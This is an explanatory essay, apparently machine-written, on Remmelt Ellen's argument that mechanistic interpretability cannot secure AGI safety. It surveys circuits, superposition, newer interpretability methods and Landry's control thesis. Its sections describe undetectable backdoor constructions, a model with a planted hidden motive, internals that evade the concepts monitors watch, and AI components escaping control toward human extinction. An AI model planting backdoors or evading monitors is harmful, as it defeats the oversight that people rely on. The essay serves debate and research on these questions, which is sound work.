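# Remmelt Ellen's argument that mechanistic interpretability cannot make AGI safe

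## The post and the research programme it criticises

Remmelt Ellen, the coordinator of the research programme AI Safety Camp, published the essay *Why mechanistic interpretability does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety* online in December 2022. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, what computations the network performs. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Ellen means machinery that learns, acts across many domains and can eventually sustain itself. Ellen argues that inspecting the inside of such machinery cannot stop it from eventually killing everyone, because the harm would build up through its interactions with the world around it.

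The essay drew attention because it attacked a line of work that many AI safety researchers held in high regard. That same winter, Redwood Research, a safety organisation, ran a month-long programme to bring more people into interpretability, which it called "a particularly promising research direction for mitigating existential risks". Most of the attention was unfriendly. GreaterWrong (2022), which mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong, lists the post at −3 points with nine comments. Criticism of the field could be well received, however. Eight months after the post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) covered similar ground and received 96 points on the related Alignment Forum.

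### What researchers look for inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed activation function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next, while the neurons' outputs are its activations, which change with the input. During training, an algorithm sets the parameters by measuring how far the network's answers are from the desired ones, adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over a vast number of examples.

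Nobody writes down the rules that a neural network learns in training. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, makes this point in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. People cannot write a program that sorts photographs or translates text really well, yet they can train a network that does, and Olah wants to know how the network does it. For decades the usual view was that nobody could find out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the "black box".

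Researchers look first for features. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a car in a picture. Olah concedes in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that the term is hard to define exactly. If a feature has to be something a person can articulate, the definition leaves out anything networks detect that people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" is a feature too. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation breaks down, but admits that this definition is fuzzier. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) still described the notion as central yet elusive.

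A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a car detector might take input from a window detector and a wheel detector and respond most strongly when the windows are above the wheels.

All this is harder to trace because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

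Suppose a network represents three features with two neurons. Treat the two activations as coordinates on a plane, and give the features the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −½, which the activation function turns into zero. The features can therefore be read without interference as long as they occur one at a time. When the first two occur together, each reads only ½, and the network can no longer distinguish two strong features from two weak ones. The first neuron's value changes for all three features, so someone who studies that neuron alone will find no single meaning in it. Large networks have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, and most features are absent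 from most inputs, so the interference stays tolerable.

### Olah's comparison with compiled software

Ellen mainly criticises the analogy on which Olah built the 2022 essay. A compiler translates a program's readable source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions without the original variable names or comments. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work out what the program does. Olah treats understanding a neural network as the same kind of problem and matches the parts as follows.

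| Compiled software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | Network architecture |
| Program memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The analogy matters because it offers a way round the "curse of dimensionality". The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with their size. A ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels already allows 2¹⁰⁰ images, about 10³⁰, and nobody can understand a network by trying them all. Considering only realistic inputs does not help much, because even realistic pictures vary in a great many ways. Olah notes, for example, that any object could enter a photograph from any side. Reverse engineers face the same problem and get past it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the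 program does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though the largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions of them.

Understanding such a description requires knowing what its variables stand for. For example, y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, but researchers cannot interpret it until they know what both activations represent. They can avoid this problem in certain simplified networks by using linear algebra to describe the operations entirely in terms of inputs and outputs. Olah concludes that in other networks, researchers must split the activations into pieces that they can understand separately.

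Olah sees some reason to expect that they can. Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information together, and activation functions operate on single neurons, which often causes features to line up with neurons. But Olah introduces this picture with "Let's assume for a moment", and then says that many neurons do not fit it and that polysemantic ones are a "really tricky problem". Olah also expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. A year later, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) still described superposition as the challenge that the research had to resolve before its larger aims came within reach. Ellen thinks the analogy with a program badly understates the difficulty, an objection that depends on how completely anyone can read a network.

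The expected safety benefit came mostly from auditing. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, interpretability would give developers a "mulligan", or second chance. Before releasing a system, they would use every available tool to see what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. Ideally, they would audit throughout development to catch such problems early. According to the same account, this would work only if the system was not actively trying to deceive the tools. The hope was to catch particular faults in time to fix them. That is much weaker than the standard Ellen applies to interpretability, which is a guarantee that a system will stay harmless for as long as it runs.

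### From private messages to a public post

The post began as a conversation on 8 November 2022, when an unnamed friend asked Ellen why the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did not campaign to prevent AGI from ever being built. Ellen guessed that Yudkowsky considered the necessary coordination practically impossible, but disagreed. Ellen thought that because humans share bodily needs and billions of years of evolution, it would be easier for them to agree not to build AGI than to keep an alien kind of machinery aligned with them for good. On 10 November the friend suggested that researchers might come to understand neural networks better than the human brain. Ellen answered that mechanistic interpretability was "a non-starter to begin with", and the friend asked why.

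Most of the technical material dates from that day and the next. The two resumed the discussion on 28 November, and on 29 November Ellen passed on two emailed comments from Forrest Landry, whose writing on why AGI cannot be safe Ellen edits. Landry supplied the general thesis that no method can keep AGI safe in the long run. Ellen applied it to interpretability, by Ellen's own account reasoning from first principles and without being a machine-learning engineer.

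Towards the end of the exchange, the friend sent Ellen a link to "The limited upside of interpretability", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in which Peter S. Park argued that the quickest way to predict a sufficiently complex system is generally to run it. Ellen pasted one side of the conversation as a comment on Park's post, noting that the friend was still checking the quoted passages and that an edited exchange would follow by 26 December. Ellen published the separate post on LessWrong on 19 December 2022 and put a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. On LessWrong it is the first in a series that Ellen describes in *Why Not Try Build Safe AGI?* as copied from one-to-one conversations with safety researchers. The other entries make the case for stopping AGI development altogether.

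The published version is a chat log with time stamps and explanatory notes that Ellen added later. It includes as little as possible of what the friend wrote, so readers see only part of the questions Ellen is answering. Park replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreeing warmly but more cautiously. Park thought interpretability "very unlikely" to contribute to long-term safety, while Ellen's title uses the word "cannot". Another commenter supposed that researchers were leaving out the wider environment for now to keep a new field manageable.

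### The argument in outline

Stripped of its conversational order, Ellen's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Mechanistic interpretability inspects internals. At best it finds errors that engineers' own optimisation methods, such as training, have put into the components.
2. Harm arises from what the components do together with their surroundings. People and machines act on a system's outputs, its hardware interacts physically with whatever is near it, and the effects spread through an environment far larger than the computation.
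3. These effects come back to the system. They change the inputs it receives next, and they influence which components go on existing and spread. Over time, on Landry's thesis of "substrate-needs convergence", this favours components whose effects sustain artificial hardware, until conditions become lethal to organic life. The components hold no record of the selection that favoured them, so nobody can read it out of their code.
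4. Inspecting the outside world cannot fill the gap. Any sensors, models or simulations that people could build would capture too little of that world to detect the feedback.
5. Since internal inspection cannot do the work of external inspection, and external inspection fails, interpretability cannot secure safety in the long run.

Few interpretability researchers would dispute that they study internals, or that a model's outputs have consequences that return as new inputs. The friend called this feedback "pretty obvious" and "not yet a failure mode". Ellen's conclusion also requires that selection by the environment lead towards lethal conditions, and that every form of outside monitoring miss this or catch it too late. The post sketches both claims. Ellen's opening summary refers to a full case that no physically possible inspection would be enough, but the post does not cover that reasoning.

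Landry's restatement, in an email that Ellen added at the end, shows how much the argument depends on that outside reasoning. Landry defines safety as the absence of premature death for everyone, and for all life, in the long term. He argues that safety requires alignment, that alignment requires error correction or some external pressure, and that error correction requires some sort of mechanistic interpretability. He then takes as already shown that AGI will kill all humans through substrate-needs convergence and that no form of interpretability can stop the process. The conclusion about interpretability follows directly from those two premises, but the email gives no independent support for them. The argument also fits poorly with Ellen's title, because it makes interpretability necessary for error correction, so any safe AGI, if one were possible, would probably need it.

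Ellen said the research would be helpful "for interpreting narrow AI", meaning systems built for limited tasks. For AGI, Ellen argued, it would give engineers false confidence that they could detect misaligned effects. It would also give company leaders a marketing tool for what Ellen calls "align-washing", after the greenwashing of fossil-fuel firms. Ellen concluded that current efforts were on balance unhelpful.

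The strength of Ellen's claim varies across the post. Ellen denies in the title that interpretability can contribute, but claims in the opening summary only that its scope is "too limited to prevent" lethal misalignment. The main list gives reasons why it is "not going to be sufficient". When the friend objected that none of the points ruled out interpretability having some value for AGI alignment, Ellen answered that they at least made the expected value much lower. Critics on LessWrong soon pointed out that an insufficient method can still contribute.

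The list has fourteen entries, which Ellen labels as "summarised only briefly". They are notes towards an argument, and none is a proof. The second reads, in full, "A single code unit can implement multiple functions." Others concern hidden backdoors, delays in correcting errors, the limits of sensors, chaotic effects and the selection of components that help keep themselves in existence. Several allude to known results in computer science, such as the impossibility of deciding in general whether a program will halt, but derive nothing about neural networks from them.

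Ellen has written out some of the entries at greater length. The fourth entry holds that monitoring the effects of one piece of code always takes more code than the piece itself. A longer version appears in Ellen's forum comments, as one of more than ten attempts to summarise Landry. There Ellen argues that tracking the side-effects of a single circuit takes a collection of circuits, each with side-effects that also need tracking. This explains why Ellen expects a regress, but it does not establish how many of those side-effects a monitor would have to track to prevent a catastrophe.

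## Can a neural network's internals be read fully enough?

Five of the fourteen entries in Remmelt Ellen's list concern the network itself rather than its surroundings. Ellen argues that different internals can compute the same function, that one unit can serve several functions, and that a unit may have effects nobody has yet observed. Ellen also argues that the possible combinations multiply until engineers can hardly define a new kind of error, let alone detect it, and that any built-in checks will catch only some of the errors the code could cause.

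### Same outputs, different internals

Suppose network A has two hidden neurons, one computing max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x), and its output is the first value minus the second, which equals x for every x. Network B has only the first neuron, so it outputs x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. As long as every input is positive, a researcher cannot distinguish A from B by their outputs. A's second neuron also stays at zero, so a researcher who records activations would take it for dead. The first negative input activates that neuron, and the two networks then give different outputs.

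Ellen's claim about equivalent internals has this form, because it covers only outputs measured over some range of inputs. The silent neuron is a simple case of what Ellen calls "hidden potential". Since AGI would alter its own later inputs, Ellen does not expect those inputs to stay within the range researchers had studied.

The example also shows why Olah wanted to read parameters. Anyone who looks at A's weights can work out what the second neuron will do at x = −3 without running the network on that input. But when a network has billions of weights, researchers mostly run it on chosen inputs and work backwards from the activations, so what they learn again depends on the inputs.

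### The hologram and the five differences from software

Ellen thinks that researchers are wrong to assign one meaning to a neuron, because a neuron is more like a piece of a hologram than a piece of a photograph. A piece of a hologram records the interference pattern of light from many parts of a scene, rather than one spot, so tilting it brings different structures into view. Ellen says the same of circuits and whole sub-networks, which have more possible meanings the larger they are. Ellen also compares them to the liver. Schoolchildren learn that it filters toxins, university students learn many other functions, and specialists find that these depend on the other organs and on what reaches the liver from them.

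Something can have many functions and still be readable. For example, a physicist can calculate what a given hologram will show from any angle. So Ellen's argument also needs the claims that nobody can foresee all the "angles" from which the world will act on a network, and that the network's parts change when developers train it further.

In an emailed list, Ellen makes five objections to Olah's comparison of neural networks with compiled software. First, Ellen expects far more interactions between the parts of a network than between the parts of a program of the same size. Second, each part of a network may have many meanings. Third, people write programs in a limited set of languages and with habits of thought that other people share, whereas nobody wrote the network. Fourth, software usually accepts standardised inputs, while a network processes whatever arrives. Fifth, a network runs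 on layers of software and hardware that its abstract description leaves out, though Ellen considers this less relevant than the other objections.

Ellen's point about inputs is the most serious. Ellen had the impression that Olah's work implicitly relied on inputs staying close to the training data, so that a circuit would keep roughly the same range of functions. Ellen's friend agreed that interpretability did not yet deal with distribution shift, but could imagine a network that pursued human flourishing whatever its inputs were. Ellen asked how anyone would design one. The friend is right that changing a system's inputs need not change its aims, but anyone relying on that has to show that the circuit behind those aims works the same way on untested inputs.

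The friend also thought developers could make networks less alien, since they choose the architecture and training process. Ellen agreed that this might work for narrow AI but doubted it would work for general AI.

### What can still be recovered from shared neurons

Superposition is the best-studied case of one unit serving several functions. Take again the three features stored in two neurons at 120-degree angles, and let a, b and c be their strengths, none of them negative. The activations are:

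first neuron = a − ½b − ½c

second neuron = (√3/2)(b − c)

A value of −½ on the first neuron could come from the second feature alone, from the third alone, or from half of each. The second neuron is zero both when only the first feature is present and when no features are.

Reading both activations together helps, but two equations cannot determine three unknowns. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to a, b and c changes neither activation. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 produce the same activations as 2, 0 and 0. But if at least one feature is always absent, only one combination fits. Activations of ½ and √3/2, for example, then occur only when the first two features are both present at full strength.

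Sparse autoencoders rely on the same assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes them as second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and can rebuild the original activations from that list. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept.

Polysemantic neurons therefore don't prove that a network is unreadable. But the method assumes that the three features don't regularly occur together. If circumstances changed so that they did, it would still return a neat but wrong answer.

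### Combinations, exceptions and backdoors

A large number of combinations prevents explanation only where no short rule covers them. A researcher can test all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, but 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers also has too many possible inputs to test, 2¹²⁸, yet a short rule explains its behaviour on all of them.

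In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that short rules can adequately explain a model, because much of its complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. They argue that an explanation that misses these edge cases is of little use for safety, since risks often arise in them. This argument is better than counting combinations because it gives a reason to expect that the omitted part will matter. It does not rule out explanations that reveal a particular fault.

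On built-in checks, Ellen asserts that undetectable backdoors "can be planted" through a model's initialisation and training. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir had proved results of this kind earlier in 2022 in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier for a client and wants to be able to change its answers later by slightly altering an input.

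In one construction, the contractor adds a component that checks each input for a hidden digital signature and changes the output when it finds one. If secure digital signatures exist, someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the unmodified version. In another construction, the contractor tampers with the random numbers used to initialise the model and then trains it normally. Even a client with all the weights and training data cannot feasibly distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering. The proof of this second result covers certain simple models, chiefly ones in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of random features, and it assumes that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard to solve.

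The theorem rules out any general guarantee that full access to a model's weights will expose a hidden function. But it concerns backdoors that someone plants deliberately with a secret key. It does not show that ordinary training produces anything comparable, or that the proof for simple models carries over to large language models.

### Do the reasons prove too much?

A commenter on LessWrong replied that Ellen's arguments "prove far too much". Any computer program also has equivalent variants, hidden potential and an explosion of combinations. Arguably, its units also serve several functions and its checks miss errors. The commenter reasoned that people plainly understand programs, so these properties don't rule out usefully understanding a neural network from its internals.

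The reply rebuts the claim that networks cannot be usefully understood, because programmers find and fix faults every day without listing everything their software could do. But it does not show that anyone could verify a large network exhaustively. Bugs in large programs go undiscovered for years, largely for the reasons Ellen gives. Engineers have proved that a few programs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, match an exact specification, but they designed seL4 with the proof in mind. Nobody has an exact specification of "never kills everyone", and training does not structure a network to make proofs easier. The rest of Ellen's case therefore matters to the extent that safety requires exhaustive verification.

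Another commenter, TsviBT, offered some support, suggesting that internals may not strongly indicate what an agent is ultimately trying to do. TsviBT also linked Ellen's point about equivalent variants to the "conceptual doppelgänger" problem, in which a system does its dangerous thinking with a different concept from the one observers are watching. Astral Codex Ten gives an everyday version, in which a model may represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor along different directions, so a detector built from examples of one may miss the others.

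### Are circuit explanations unique?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers need circuits as well as features to explain behaviour. Ellen's doubts about equivalent internals then raise the practical question of whether researchers who find a circuit that accounts for a behaviour could equally well have found a different one.

Even a very small network can have many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They enumerated its sub-networks and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. That made some 45,500 explanations in all, most of them incompatible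 with one another. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Ellen's claim is about different code with the same function, but Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for a single piece of code. Their result is in one way a bigger problem for interpretability, because it leaves researchers unsure of the mechanism even when they can inspect the whole network. However, they found fewer explanations when they trained networks on more tasks at once, up to four. They also caution that large language models may behave differently, and that an explanation that predicts behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough even if it isn't unique.

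Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters copy a token (a word or piece of a word) from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers trained small networks to use two different rules, their tests did detect the difference.

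So different-looking circuits may be alternative descriptions of one mechanism that differ because the search procedure has to choose among redundant connections. This supports Ellen's premise but makes it less threatening, since the variants still agreed when the inputs changed. However, the inputs only changed from common to rare words, a much milder change than the upheavals Ellen expects AGI to cause.

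Other work is less encouraging. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how researchers analyse a circuit and concluded that circuit-level evidence does not hold up when those choices change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier findings that one common method returns markedly different circuits when researchers only paraphrase the prompts. As a partial remedy, it guarantees that a circuit's structure will stay the same under limited changes to the data used to find it. This is progress on distribution shift, but the guarantee does not cover inputs beyond those limits.

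### Do neurons have one job each?

Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed a group of 18 neurons from a language model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. Each question put to the model required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Yavuz picked 12 influential neurons for each question and overwrote them with the values they took when the model answered only the first step. This usually changed the answer to the intermediate one ("France" in this example), while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested every subset of the 12 influential neurons.

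| Model | Questions tested | Full group shifts the answer | Two non-overlapping subsets each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Often a few neurons were enough, and in 17 of the 28 successful cases two non-overlapping sets were each enough on their own. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, though Yavuz treats that pattern as exploratory. The effects carried over to rephrasings of a question but were much weaker on other questions.

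In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. An ordinary test with random neurons as the control would not have revealed this, and a researcher might have wrongly attributed a function to the neurons.

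Larger components look even less specialised. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that disabling the components in one task's circuit damages a second, unrelated task about as much as disabling the second task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific. But only a small fraction of the neurons in each example's circuit recurred across examples of the same task, so a description based on a few examples would leave much out. Single neurons can also be ambiguous. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses language-model agents to explain neurons, describes one that responds to both causation and prepositions.

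All this supports Ellen's view that units have several functions, but a neuron with several meanings may still play an identifiable part in a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this. It found that neurons in the models' feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. The conference version reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour in a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

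### How much do the newest methods cover?

Sparse autoencoders raised high hopes in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model later got different results, and features turned out vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection. A result from Anthropic closely fits Ellen's warning about hidden potential. When Anthropic suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code in its Claude Mythos Preview model, the model became more aggressive, apparently because those features had been helping it recognise actions to avoid.

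Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another as a model turns a prompt into an output. Anthropic's researchers applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A newer approach has language models describe activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from the text alone. They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

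1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a replication on a Qwen model, reached 0.7.

These scores measure how much of an activation the text preserves, not how much of the model's behaviour it explains, and the missing part could be trivial or decisive. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting that a model was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, converted the edit back into activations, and altered the rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something real in the model. But descriptions can also include invented details. When the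 model was processing a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

The method also gives up some of the original aim, because it relies on one network that nobody has read to describe another. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* quotes the developers' warning that the describing model is a black box and could report structure that is not there. Ellen makes a similar point about checks that have limits of their own. Still, the method can find things that older tools miss. In a test on a model with a planted hidden motive, sparse autoencoders picked out individual quirks but not the idea that connected them, while the text descriptions often identified that idea.

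Another method, Anthropic's Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in a model's vocabulary: the one that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) explains that there are more of these directions than dimensions, so an activation can be broken down into them in more than one way. In practice only a few are strongly active at once, the same condition that made the two-neuron example readable.

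A model can still write fluently when these representations are suppressed, but it struggles with more complex reasoning, so the lens captures something important. But Astral Codex Ten quotes Anthropic's finding that the readable part typically carries only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's representation, so most of what a model represents lies elsewhere. In an email that Ellen reproduces, Forrest Landry expects the danger to come from many small effects spread throughout a system, not from any single function a person could name. A lens built from vocabulary words is poorly suited to finding such effects.

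## Effects outside the network and the limits of control

Remmelt Ellen thinks that even if researchers could read every computation inside a network, they would still miss what decides whether AGI is safe, because the harm depends on what happens to its outputs after they leave the machine. Ellen's case depends mainly on this claim.

### Two feedback loops

In the first loop that Ellen describes, outputs change the world, and the changed world supplies the next inputs. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, x for its input, y for its output and w for the state of the world, with t counting the steps:

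y(t) = f(x(t), θ)

w(t+1) = g(w(t), y(t))

x(t+1) = s(w(t+1))

Interpretability researchers study f, the function the network computes. To know which inputs the network will meet later, they would also need g, the way the world responds, and s, what the sensors pick up. For example, a network that sets taxi fares changes where people travel, so next month's demand figures may be unlike anything in its training data. Ellen's friend thought this feedback loop worked by retraining the network on new inputs. Ellen first accepted this, then added that the loop works mostly without retraining, though learning makes it stronger.

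Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, made a related point in a talk at MIT, which he summarised in *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety*. Leahy expects AGI to learn as it runs and to move much of its thinking into its surroundings, as a person does a long sum on paper. Reasoning about such a system then requires a model of its environment and a model of how it learns. This argument does not depend on Landry's thesis about selection, and it leaves room for a remedy. Investigators can look beyond the network and read an agent's files and messages, provided it writes them in a form people understand.

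The second loop concerns which components persist. Suppose two versions of a program behave identically in every test, but the side-effects of one lead people or machines to make 1% more copies of it than of the other in each round of copying. If that version starts as one copy in a thousand, it will make up half the population after about 694 rounds, even though neither version contains a plan to spread. In the last entry on the list, Ellen expects that some AI components will likewise happen to have effects that lead to more code with those effects. Ellen considers this loop fundamental and the first a secondary process that speeds up the harm.

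Researchers could not learn why the successful version spread by reading its code, because the reason lies partly in how others reacted to it. But if they noticed the spread, they could compare the two versions, find where they differ and test what the difference does. Ellen's point is therefore an argument against relying on internal inspection alone, but not against combining it with observation of the outside world.

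### From selection to extinction

Substrate-needs convergence is Landry's thesis about where the second loop leads. The "substrate" is the physical material that the machinery consists of. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a later summary that Ellen helped edit, sets out the argument in nine steps, here in shortened form:

1. No system, however intelligent, can sense, model and act on its environment completely.
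2. Machinery that modifies itself will have effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Some of its parts will therefore come to act in ways that favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Holding off this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. The growth-oriented parts gradually replace the others.
7. Silicon machinery and biological life have incompatible physical needs.
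8. Self-sustaining machinery has a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. In the long run, the machinery destroys all biological life as a side-effect, whatever values its designers gave it.

This differs from instrumental convergence, the more familiar idea that an agent with almost any goal will seek resources to achieve it. Here the system as a whole may sincerely want to protect people. The summary compares the process to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that begin to multiply when they shouldn't, but a few escape and kill the host. The summary leaves open whether a superintelligence would control its parts better or worse than a body does, which affects how likely the outcome is.

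Step 7 rests on facts such as the heat and toxic chemicals of chip manufacturing. But factories already coexist with people, so the step leads to extinction only if the machinery keeps expanding. One LessWrong commenter objected that machines could expand into the rest of the solar system instead. Ellen answered that a population of components does not make collective decisions, and that parts that stayed on Earth would not have to spend resources on leaving. The commenter then asked why Hindus in India still protected cows they could profitably eat. Ellen replied that examples from human society do not apply to self-sufficient machinery.

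Ellen and at least one critic agree that step 5 is the crux. Its proof is outside the summary's scope. When a reader asked where to find one, Ellen said it was difficult to convey a proof in an unfamiliar analytical language, and asked for patience and long conversations. For now, the case for step 5 rests on the less formal reasons Ellen and Landry have given.

### Landry's six requirements

Landry argues that every safety method is a feedback process, and that every feedback process needs the same six things. A thermostat is an example of a feedback process.

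| Requirement | In a thermostat | In the control of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A thermometer | Data about the AGI and what it takes in |
| Modelling | "Heating warms the room" | A model of the AGI's key aspects |
| Prediction | "Without heating, the room will get too cold" | A forecast of outputs before the AGI acts |
| Comparison | The chosen temperature | A reference that defines "safe" |
| Signalling | A wire to the boiler | A link from the model to whatever constrains the AGI |
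| Effective action | A boiler strong enough for the house | Enough power over inputs, internal processes or outputs |

According to Landry, none of the six can be complete enough for AGI, and the lack of any one would be fatal, so each gives a partly independent argument against alignment. But a thermostat also meets none of them completely, and it keeps a house warm even though it measures the air in only one spot and cannot predict who will open a window. Landry's words "complete enough" allow for this, but the email does not specify how much is enough for AGI or how to work it out.

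Several of Ellen's entries give reasons why control might fall short, and two of them concern monitoring. The fourth entry, that monitoring a piece of code takes more code than the piece contains, is plausible only if the monitor has to track all of the code's effects. For example, a rule a few lines long can cap the number of payments that a model with billions of parameters makes in a day. The seventh entry is about delay, which matters more the faster errors grow. An error that doubles every hour is nearly 17 million times larger after a day, while one that doubles every year has grown by about 0.2%.

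Ellen notes in the eleventh entry that sensors have a smallest detectable difference and that information from distant places loses detail on the way. In the ninth entry, Ellen says that a program's logic is only a small part of what its hardware does physically. For example, repeatedly reading one row of some memory chips can flip bits in the next row, which nobody would learn from the program's logic. Ellen adds in the tenth entry that deterministic mechanisms cannot give deterministic results in an unpredictable environment. This is true, but engineers usually need results only to stay within bounds.

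Landry also asks what would correct errors in the error-correcting system, and expects a regress in which each corrector needs another. Such a regress ends when checking is much simpler than doing. For instance, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to multiply them to check the answer. Nobody has a comparably simple check for whether a system will stay harmless forever, so Landry's worry is stronger for permanent harmlessness than for particular faults.

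Landry's emailed syllogism uses none of this material. It assumes both convergence and the failure of interpretability to stop it. The inference doesn't depend on anything about neurons, circuits or features, so the conclusion that the method cannot stop extinction would follow just as well if the second assumption were about off switches or government inspection instead of mechanistic interpretability. Landry also names a second possible source of alignment, external incentives, which a failure of interpretability would not affect. Ellen has a separate argument against those, that AI systems would come to trade among themselves and no longer need to exchange anything with humans, but the post only mentions it.

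### What Rice's theorem rules out

Ellen's eighth entry concerns programs whose behaviour people can often predict only by running them. Ellen's example is the Busy Beaver, which runs longest among programs of a given size that eventually halt. Elsewhere, Ellen argues that no shortcut algorithm can assess the new algorithms a self-modifying AGI would introduce, and compares this to Rice's theorem of 1953.

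Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of this kind.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an algorithm can tell whether any given program ever outputs "launch". For any program P, one could then write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and, if P finishes, outputs "launch". Applying the algorithm to the new program would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs, so the assumed algorithm cannot exist.

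*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AGI and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs. This is correct for a universal verifier, one that has to be right about every system, but a proof may still exist for a particular system. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints 0 will provably never print "launch". The same paper notes that the theorem does not cover structural properties, such as having at most 100 internal states. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) adds that the theorem requires the programs to be Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation. A fixed network that processes inputs of limited size in a fixed number of steps does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not apply to it, although checking every input would still take far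 too long.

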